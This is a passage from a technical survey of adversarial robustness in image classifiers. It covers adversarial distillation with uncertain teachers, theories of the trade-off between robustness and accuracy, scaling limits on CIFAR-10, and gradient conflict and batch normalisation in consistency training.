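An example is transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's output closer to what the teacher gives under its own attack than to what it gives on the clean image. For example, a two-class teacher might give (0.99, 0.01) on a clean image and (0.5, 0.5) under its own attack. If the student's attack produces (0.7, 0.3), the divergence is 0.78 from the clean output and 0.08 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the example is transferable. If it produces (0.98, 0.02), the divergences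 are 0.004 and 0.60, so the example is not transferable.

With RSLAD, 98% of training images were transferable for the Chen teacher and 68% for Rebuffi, but only 20% for Bartoldson and 15% for Gowal. In one test with Bartoldson, the researchers trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued with only the 4,839 transferable ones. Its final AutoAttack accuracy was 44.00%, compared with 44.42% when all images were used throughout. Clean accuracy fell more, from 84.28% to 80.70%.

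Their method, SAAD, keeps every image but weights its distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example:

w = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p = g(x + δ_S)

Entropy is zero for a completely certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the two-class example, the transferable image gets a weight of 0.61 and the other gets 0.10. Entropy is only a rough substitute for transferability, with an AUROC of 0.772, but using it avoids the need for a separate attack on the teacher.

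A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, mainly those with a low weight w. The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both versions of SAAD build on IGDM and average the student's weights late in training, so the table also shows IGDM with averaging.

| Training | Teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 82.70% | 46.46% |
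| IGDM | Gowal | 85.67% | 44.76% |
| IGDM with weight averaging | Gowal | 86.09% | 48.18% |
| SAAD | Gowal | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| SAAD-C | Gowal | 86.39% | 49.72% |
| IGDM | Chen, larger version | 85.31% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | Chen, larger version | 85.78% | 52.69% |

SAAD improved robust accuracy by 5.6 points over IGDM, but by only 2.2 points when IGDM also used weight averaging. SAAD-C looks like the better compromise, although it is sensitive to the weight on its clean term. Raising this weight from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced robust accuracy from 49.72% to 42.65%.

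SAAD raised robust accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% on CIFAR-100 with another confident teacher, and from 22.52% to 23.42% on Tiny ImageNet. When a developer can choose the teacher, that choice matters more than the weighting. Plain IGDM with the larger Chen teacher was more robust than SAAD with the Gowal teacher.

### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

Transferability helps predict which teachers will fail but does not explain why confident targets are harmful. In a second paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung trace the harm to particular training images.

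For each of several student architectures, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using ten random starts for each of six training methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy and attacked every training image. An image belongs to the robustly unlearnable set if all 60 models misclassify it under attack.

| Student | Unlearnable images | Share of the 50,000 training images |
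|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

The last count is uncertain because the paper reports the same figure for this network on CIFAR-100, probably through a copying error. The other rows still show that larger networks can learn many images that smaller ones cannot. A large robust teacher may therefore be confidently correct on an image for which a small student has no usable robust features.

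### Why confident targets cause memorisation

Lee and Chung's theory uses an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image consists of several patches, one containing the signal and the others random noise. The signal is a feature u in learnable images and a different feature v in unlearnable ones, and the class determines its sign.

The student is a two-layer network whose output is equivalent to

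f(x) = Σ (w_r · x_p)³, summed over all filters r and patches p

The theory requires w_r · v = 0 for every filter, so only the noise patches in an unlearnable image, and not its signal, can affect the student's output.

Let m = y f(x) be the student's margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct, and let m_T be the teacher's margin. The distillation loss is

σ(m_T) log(1 + e^(−m)) + σ(−m_T) log(1 + e^m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

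The soft target for the correct class is σ(m_T), and the gradient with respect to the student's margin is σ(m) − σ(m_T). On an unlearnable image, the student starts with a margin close to zero:

| Target | Probability of the correct class | Gradient at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with margin 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Teacher with margin 4 | 0.982 | −0.482 |
| Hard label | 1 | −0.5 |

The confident teacher pushes the student's margin up with 96% of the force of a hard label, so its soft label has almost no softening effect. Training then goes through these stages:

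1. The student learns u first, because nearly every image contains it. As its margins on learnable images grow, their gradients fade.
2. The gradients from unlearnable images remain large, because the student cannot use v.
3. The student can reduce the loss on these images only by fitting their noise patches. If a filter's response to such a patch is c, it adds c³ to the output, with a slope of 3c². The response therefore grows at a rate proportional to c², slowly at first and then very fast. Under a constant push, growing from 0.01 to 0.1 takes ten times as long as growing from 0.1 to 1.
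4. Once the student has memorised a noise pattern, an attacker can add a little of that pattern to a new image and override the signal u.

The uncertain teacher prevents the third stage. The gradient it gives the student is zero when the student's margin m is zero, and pushes the margin back toward zero if it moves away.

Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student learns u under either teacher. The student's robust error on new learnable images approaches zero with the uncertain teacher, but is at least about one half, no better than guessing, with the confident teacher. Hard labels have the same effect as the confident teacher, but even training with hard labels succeeds when there are no unlearnable images.

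The proof depends on several strong simplifications:

- The student's inability to use v is an assumption, so the theory does not explain why real networks find some images unlearnable.
- Signal and noise occupy separate patches, and u and v are orthogonal.
- During training, attacks change only the signal patch. At test time, they can change the whole image.
- The number of unlearnable images is tiny, at most proportional to the logarithm of the dimension of a patch. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they make up a tenth of the training set.
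- The dimension has to be at least roughly the square of the number of training images. With 50,000 images, that would be about 2.5 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.
- The uncertain teacher has a margin of exactly zero on unlearnable images, and the confident teacher's margin is at least of the order of the dimension, far above 4. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher also covers only a limited training time, though one long enough for memorisation to occur with the confident teacher.

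The dimension requirement may be stricter than necessary. In a simulation with 200 images and only 100 dimensions, the confident teacher's student still overfitted severely, but the uncertain teacher's student did not.

### Evidence from real images

Lee and Chung also tested whether real networks treat unlearnable images as noise. They shuffled the labels of these images and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The network still fitted almost all of the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy was nearly the same throughout training as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced test accuracy.

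Another experiment replaced up to 20% of a learnable training set with unlearnable images. Robust overfitting worsened with plain adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher, but the Chen teacher's student remained stable.

Varying the perturbation bound provides a further test, because a smaller bound leaves fewer unlearnable images. The next table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 student when its teacher is Chen, the most uncertain of four teachers, or Gowal, the least uncertain.

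| Bound | Unlearnable images | Chen teacher | Gowal teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.7 points |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.6 points |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.0 points |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.6 points |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.8 points |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost every image is learnable, as the theory predicts.

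### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If the theory is right, a good teacher should be uncertain about the student's unlearnable images. Using 60 models to find these images would take a lot of compute, so Lee and Chung use the training images that a single adversarially trained model, at its peak, misclassifies under attack. For each teacher, they then average the entropy of its outputs on attacked versions of these images.

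Across 19 public teachers for CIFAR-10, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy was no use for choosing a teacher, and in one comparison it correlated negatively with the student's.

They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is about 2.30.

| | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
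|---|---|---|
| Entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Student's clean accuracy, average | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's AutoAttack accuracy, average | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's fall from peak robust accuracy, average | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The high-entropy teacher was better with all five methods, but late memorisation explains only part of its advantage. At the end of training, its students led by 12.5 points under a 20-step attack. The lead is about 5.8 points when each group is measured at its peak, so early stopping would remove only about half of the difference. The teachers also differ in architecture and training data, which may account for some of the rest.

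CIARD retrains its robust teacher on the true labels. The entropy criterion gives a reason for caution about this, because retraining could make the teacher more confident on the images where the student needs uncertain targets. A clean teacher is also likely to be very confident on its training images, but in MTARD and Double Distillation its targets apply only to clean inputs, where the student can use more features.

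High entropy is a useful criterion for choosing among teachers that are already robust, as all 19 in the comparison were, with at least 55% robust accuracy. It is not enough on its own, because a teacher that gave every class the same probability on every image would have the highest possible entropy and teach the student nothing.

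## Whether invariance must cost accuracy

Nearly every robust network described so far is less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network of the same kind. No training method can avoid this drop in accuracy if the task itself causes it, but better methods could remove it if the cause is a shortage of data or a poorly chosen objective. Gradient conflict and the handling of images near the decision boundary may reduce accuracy further during training.

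### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which robustness necessarily costs accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

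A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is centered three standard deviations to the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature alone when p = 0.95.

An attacker who can change every feature by ε = 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. The reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

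δ · p / (1 − p)

if ε is at least 2η. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy. Counting 100 typical inputs shows why:

1. On clean inputs, the weak features always come from the correct class. The reliable feature agrees with them in 95 inputs and conflicts with them in five.
2. The classifier makes one error. The best case for robustness is that this error falls on a conflicting input, so the classifier follows the weak features in four conflicts out of five.
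3. The attack reverses the weak features, which creates a conflict in the 95 inputs where there was none. These inputs now look just like the conflicting clean ones, so the classifier follows the weak features in 80% of them and gets only 19 right.
4. In the other five inputs, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class, and the classifier gets all five wrong.

The limit rises to 76% at 4% clean error and to 95% at 5%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches the 95% limit. More data cannot raise these limits, because the theorem also applies to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly.

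The argument assumes that the weak features contain information the reliable one lacks, that the attack is strong enough to reverse them, and that no other feature settles the conflicts. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for the first two assumptions in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain threshold of predictiveness. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more of the weak pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

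The third assumption is doubtful for photographs, since people can still recognise most images after an attack. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore fragile features. They add that a network may depend on such features even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, so robust training could lower its accuracy.

### Classes that lie far apart

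Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image data do not fit this model. Two images of different classes would have to be at most ε apart for a permitted perturbation to turn one into the other, and at most 2ε apart for the same perturbed image to come from either. They therefore looked for the closest pairs of images from different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference in any colour value.

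| Data | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Twice the usual bound, 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes. The figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. All the distances are greater than 2ε, and those for CIFAR-10 are more than three times 2ε.

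Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the largest perturbation allowed. Out of all possible images of every class, this classifier finds the one nearest to the input and predicts its class. For example, if every cat image is at least 0.2 from every image of another class, a cat image perturbed by 0.031 is within 0.031 of the cat class and at least 0.169 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

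The theorem requires the classes themselves to be far apart, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial classes overlap, because a normal distribution can produce any value, yet a sample from them would easily pass the same test. Random examples are nearly always far apart in a space with many dimensions. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest of a billion pairs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, compared with a perturbation bound of 0.06. The measured distances therefore do not rule out the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

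Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They use the test set as evidence that close pairs are rare, and they support the theorem with proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

Even if such a classifier exists, training may not produce it. The classifier in the proof depends on every possible cat image, but a developer has only those in the training set. If a new cat image is 0.35 from the nearest training cat and 0.30 from the nearest training dog, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image labels it a dog. This can happen even when the classes are far apart, because separation doesn't limit the distance between images of the same class.

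Yang and colleagues used a ten-step attack with a bound of 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Their results show how large the difference between training and test images can be.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
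| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

The adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training images correctly, with and without an attack, so it can represent a function that is accurate and robust on those images. However, this function does not generalize to new images. Dropout raised robust test accuracy by 3.7 points but clean test accuracy by only 0.2. It narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack mostly because the network fit the training images less closely.

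On Restricted ImageNet, where the bound is much smaller, TRADES with a weight of 1 lost only 1.2 points of clean accuracy and reached 79.90% under attack. The loss therefore depends heavily on the task and the perturbation set. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent and comes from current methods. Their evidence shows that training methods generalise poorly, but not that better methods could remove the whole loss on CIFAR-10.

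### Too little data

Robust classifiers may generalise poorly simply because they need more training samples. According to Yang and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues described a linear classification problem in which robustness requires more samples than clean accuracy does.

A variant of the task with weak features shows how this can happen. It has no reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The attack is too weak to reverse the features, so a classifier that gives them equal weights is almost perfect with or without an attack. A learner is not given these weights and estimates each one by averaging the feature's product with the label over the training examples.

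With ten examples, the learner's clean accuracy is about 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is only about 16%. With 100 examples, its robust accuracy is about 99.8%. The weights contain random errors, which largely cancel when the learner adds up thousands of features of a clean input. An attacker moves each feature against the sign of its estimated weight, so the errors add up instead.

This explains why robust accuracy can be low, but clean accuracy stays high throughout the example. An invented regression problem shows how robust training can lower clean accuracy through a different mechanism. Suppose the correct answer is 1·x₁ + 0·x₂, and the clean training examples happen not to vary in x₁ or x₂. A learner that prefers small coefficients sets both to zero. Across all clean inputs, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, so the learner's mean squared error is 1.

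The training data now include one perturbed example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and its correct answer, 1. The smallest coefficients that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5, which raise the clean error to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The new example is labeled correctly, but the training data don't determine which variable is responsible for the answer.

Unlabelled inputs can supply that information, because they show that x₂ varies much more than x₁. The first model labels these inputs, and a second model is trained to fit the perturbed example while otherwise staying as close as possible to those labels. The second model's coefficients are 10/11 and 1/11, and its clean error is about 0.09. The first model's labels were poor, but staying close to them limited the second model's use of x₂, because using x₂ would have greatly changed its predictions on ordinary inputs.

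Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data in this way, to reduce the trade-off. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled data and obtained at most 85.49% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than eight points below ordinary training. This is a weak test of the idea because it leaves out the unlabelled images. As described earlier, Uesato and colleagues found that such images can greatly raise robust accuracy, although too many irrelevant ones lower both clean and robust accuracy.

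When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because it worked like data augmentation. With the full training sets, it lowered clean accuracy. This seems to contradict the explanation that limited data causes the loss in accuracy. But the full CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images, and the loss could still shrink with far more.

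Later results suggest that more training data reduces the accuracy lost to robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a large WideResNet on 500 million images, most of them from generative models. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' robust network and 95.2% for their ordinary one. The new network was also larger, so data may not account for the whole improvement. The remaining gap of 1.5 points probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because an ordinary network with the same size and data would probably exceed 95.2%.

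### When the perturbation changes the true label

The arguments about separation and limited data assume that every permitted perturbation leaves the true label alone. If some do not, as when an augmentation turns a 6 upside down, a model can be too invariant as well as too sensitive. Researchers distinguish two kinds of failure:

- A sensitivity adversarial example is a perturbed input whose true label is unchanged, although the model's prediction changes.
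- An invariance adversarial example is a perturbed input whose true label changes, although the model's prediction stays the same.

"True label" here usually means the label people would give. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how invariant even ordinary networks can be. They built an invertible network, which loses no information as it processes an image. Some of its final values are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. Because every step is reversible, one can combine the logits from one image with the remaining values from another and compute the image that produces this combination.

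The resulting images looked like the second image but had all the logits of the first, so on ImageNet the network gave exactly the same 1,000 probabilities to pictures with entirely different content. It was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, between those of a ResNet-18 (30.4%) and a ResNet-50 (24.7%). A gradient-based search also found images of this kind for a ResNet-152, though their logits matched only approximately.

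Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. They propose a loss that also discourages the network from encoding information about the label in outputs it does not use for classification. Their examples allow input changes of any size and come from networks without robust training, so they do not show that robust training causes excessive invariance.

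*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MNIST with bounded perturbations. For each digit, an algorithm found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it as far as the bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% agreed on the same new digit.

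| Largest change per pixel | Label changed, automatic | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automatic results cover 100 digits per bound. The evaluators labelled the original digits almost perfectly, so the changes were not due to careless labelling.

Models that resist perturbations did worse on the altered digits than an ordinary network. On automatically altered digits whose most common human label had changed, the ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time at a bound of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4, while a network trained adversarially at 0.3 agreed 0% and 16%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of bounds. Networks trained at larger bounds did worse on these digits, and even those trained at bounds below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network.

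One model was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically at that bound, its predictions matched the original labels in 96% of cases but matched the labels people gave the altered images in only about 60%. On 50 digits altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels in 12% of cases, close to chance. The guarantee is valid, but it means the model keeps the original label even where people see a different digit.

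This excessive invariance did not show up in clean accuracy, because digits like the altered ones do not occur in the test set. MNIST consists of tidy, centred digits, so a model can succeed with features that work only for such digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a good and very robust clue to an 8 in MNIST, but not in handwriting generally. Adding shifts and rotations to adversarial training made the models agree more with people's labels, though models trained with large bounds still did worse than an ordinary network.

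A single perturbation bound cannot suit every image. If the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.25, a model that resists all changes up to 0.3 must misclassify that 5. Lowering the bound to 0.2 avoids this error, but the model may then fail on larger, harmless changes. A better measure of similarity would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

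The bounds on MNIST are about ten times as large as the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so these percentages do not apply to CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is a separate ImageNet class.

### A different definition of robust error

Even where the most likely label stays the same, its probability can vary. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual training objective penalises a model for following this variation. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities and q(x) the model's. The usual robust error and their alternative, SCORE (short for self-consistent robust error), are

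usual robust error = average over x of [ max over x′ of KL( p(x), q(x′) ) ]

SCORE = average over x of [ max over x′ of KL( p(x′), q(x′) ) ]

The usual robust error compares the model's output on the perturbed input with the true label probabilities for the clean input, which rewards invariance. SCORE compares the output with the true probabilities for the perturbed input. It still measures error at the worst perturbation, but allows the output to change when the true probabilities do.

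Suppose two equally common images, A and B, lie in each other's perturbation sets. The only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

| Model's probability of "cat" | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.75 for both | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The first model is exactly right about both images, yet the second has the lower error by the usual measure. Pang and colleagues regard this as a paradox and one of the main reasons for the trade-off.

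The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Both models predict "cat" for both images, so they have the same clean and robust accuracy. More generally, in a two-class problem where the most likely label is constant throughout each perturbation set, a model can minimise the usual error without predicting the less likely class. Pang and colleagues assume a constant label when they measure accuracy, so SCORE gives the same robust accuracy as the usual definition. Under this assumption, the usual definition alone does not explain lost accuracy, although excessive smoothing could still do harm when a network has limited capacity or data.

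A second difficulty is that SCORE requires the true probabilities for perturbed images, which nobody knows. Pang and colleagues therefore derive bounds. If a true distance replaces KL divergence in both definitions, then

|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

where C is the average of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) within each perturbation set. Lowering the usual error helps at first, because it lowers the upper bound. Once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound, so SCORE must eventually rise. With the difference in the probability of "cat" as the distance, C is 0.3 in the example. The accurate model has a usual error of 0.3 and a SCORE of 0, while the constant model has 0.15 for both.

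Pang and colleagues suggest that this could explain robust overfitting but do not consider the explanation conclusive. On an artificial problem, SCORE did begin to rise when the usual error reached C, but C is unknown for real images.

The method keeps the usual objective but replaces KL divergence with squared error, which also limits how large the loss can become. The table gives averages over five runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all with early stopping.

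| Training | Distance | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

Squared error improved both clean and robust accuracy, most clearly the clean accuracy of TRADES. With a larger network and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 61%. Part of that gain came from a lower consistency weight. With squared error throughout, reducing the weight from 6 to 3 raised average clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

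These results support squared error as a practical choice, but they are weak evidence for the theory. The modified loss still rewards invariance because it compares the output for x′ with a target for x. Pang and colleagues also accept that, even under their definition, a trade-off can remain when data are limited.

### The best robust accuracy and the human limit

Bunzel compared 98 CIFAR-10 models, none newer than 2024, at 8/255, and the highest robust accuracy was the 75.28% mentioned earlier. ImageNet researchers usually use a bound of 4/255, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected its ImageNet classifiers by their AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. As its title indicates, a robust classifier does not necessarily categorize images the way people do.

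Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could raise the CIFAR-10 figure. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. In the formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

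The fit showed that earlier networks were too large for their training data. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher than the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and used about as much training computation. The largest run raised the record to 73.71%.

The long-range prediction is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, and a better method could follow a different curve.

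To see whether people reach a similar limit, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and they got about 64% right. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

An image counted as valid if at least two of four judges (the three researchers and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one researcher did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object, while others seemed to show an object of a different class. Perturbations within 8/255 therefore appear able to change the correct label of some CIFAR-10 photographs. Yang and colleagues' distances could not reveal this, because they were measured only between images already in the dataset.

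The count of 727 probably overestimates how often the attack changes the label. The researchers' accuracy was about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the same images, but they still got roughly one in ten wrong, so some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognise before the attack.

The 90.46% figure is also not a human equivalent of robust accuracy, because the attack searched for perturbations that fool the network. An attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further. Three researchers are a small sample, and the close match with the predicted plateau could be a coincidence.

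Removing the invalid images from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so label-changing perturbations may make a perfect score impossible, but they don't explain why networks do so much worse than people.

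## Accuracy lost through the way the loss is trained

Besides the limits set by the data and labels, the training procedure can reduce accuracy, for instance when the consistency loss conflicts with the classification loss. A developer can fix that without new data. Waseda and colleagues changed how the loss moves a network's features. Other researchers changed how training treats images close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches.

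### The two parts of a symmetric loss

Waseda and colleagues begin with a plain consistency loss on features:

α L(f(x′), y) + β L(f(x), y) + γ D(z′, z)

Here z and z′ are the features of the clean and perturbed input, D is the cosine distance and γ is the consistency weight. Gradients flow through both passes, so the gradient of D(z′, z) is the sum of the gradients of two one-sided losses:

- D(z′, constant z) moves the perturbed features towards the clean ones.
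- D(constant z′, z) moves the clean features towards the perturbed ones.

A single linear layer with weights W shows the difference. Its clean features are z = Wx, and its features under attack are z′ = Wx + Wδ. The first loss shrinks Wδ, the error that the attack causes, while the second pulls z towards z′, which contains this error. Since the attack finds a new δ at every step, the second loss pulls the clean features towards a target that keeps changing and has little to do with the class.

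### Gradient conflict

Two losses are in gradient conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so a small gradient descent step on one raises the other. Suppose that, for two weights, the classification loss has the gradient (3, 1) and the consistency loss has the gradient (−2, 1), which gives a dot product of −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the classification loss alone lowers that loss by about 1.0, while a step on the sum of both losses lowers the classification loss by only about 0.5.

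Waseda and colleagues measured the conflict between the two gradients in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the plain loss, the cosine similarity between the gradients stayed near zero, and more than 40% of the parameters were in conflict. The share stayed around 50% when they varied the batch size, so small batches did not explain the conflict.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and opposite signs for about half of the weights. Training with each one-sided loss separately gave more convincing evidence. Moving only the clean features produced strong conflict, while moving only the perturbed features, which requires a stop-gradient on z, raised the average similarity to 0.68. The plain loss probably has a similarity near zero because it adds a helpful part and a harmful part that roughly cancel.

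### Batch normalisation with mixed inputs

The other problem that Waseda and colleagues found lies in batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. It rescales each feature with the mean μ and variance σ² of that feature over a batch of images:

normalised value = (value − μ) / √(σ² + a tiny constant)

The layer then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of μ and σ², which it uses after training, when images may arrive one at a time.

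A normalisation layer shared by clean and perturbed images suits neither group if their statistics differ. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 on clean images and 0 on perturbed ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. Over equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. The shared layer then turns a typical clean value of 2 into 0.71 and a typical perturbed value of 0 into −0.71, although separate statistics would turn both into 0. The later layers must handle a difference that normalisation could have removed.

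Waseda and colleagues adapted a remedy from earlier work, giving clean and perturbed images separate normalisation layers while sharing all other weights. After training, the network uses the layers for perturbed images on every input, because it can't detect whether an image has been attacked. In support of their diagnosis, Waseda and colleagues report that the running means fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch with shared layers and were steadier with separate ones.

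### Why neither change is enough alone

This table shows the effect of both changes on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Consistency loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| With separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| With both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

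The stop-gradient alone removed the conflict but lowered both accuracies. Waseda and colleagues argue that this happened because it also removes half of the pull between the two sets of features. The features drifted further apart than under the plain loss, so shared statistics fitted them even worse. Once each group had its own layers, the drift did less harm and the stop-gradient helped.

The other networks show a similar interaction. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in clean accuracy, then in AutoAttack accuracy, from adding a stop-gradient.

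| Network and data | Shared normalisation | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.46, −1.29 | +1.16, +1.34 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | +0.35, +0.87 | +1.14, +0.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +1.32, +0.49 | +4.63, −0.20 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | +0.12, −0.96 | +5.15, +0.14 |

With separate normalisation, the stop-gradient mostly improves clean accuracy, and the benefit is much larger with 100 classes. Robust accuracy depends more on separate normalisation, which raised it by 1.5 to 6.1 points without a stop-gradient. Differences below about half a point mean little, since repeated runs of the finished method had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points.

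Gradient similarity is a poor predictor of accuracy. In the ResNet-18 table, the network with the highest similarity has the lowest accuracy, and separate normalisation helped while barely changing the similarity. Conflict between gradients may well reduce accuracy, but a drop in measured conflict doesn't show that a change was worthwhile.

### The complete method

AR-AT, the finished method, also borrows the predictor from SimSiam. A small network h tries to predict the clean features from the perturbed ones, which gives the loss

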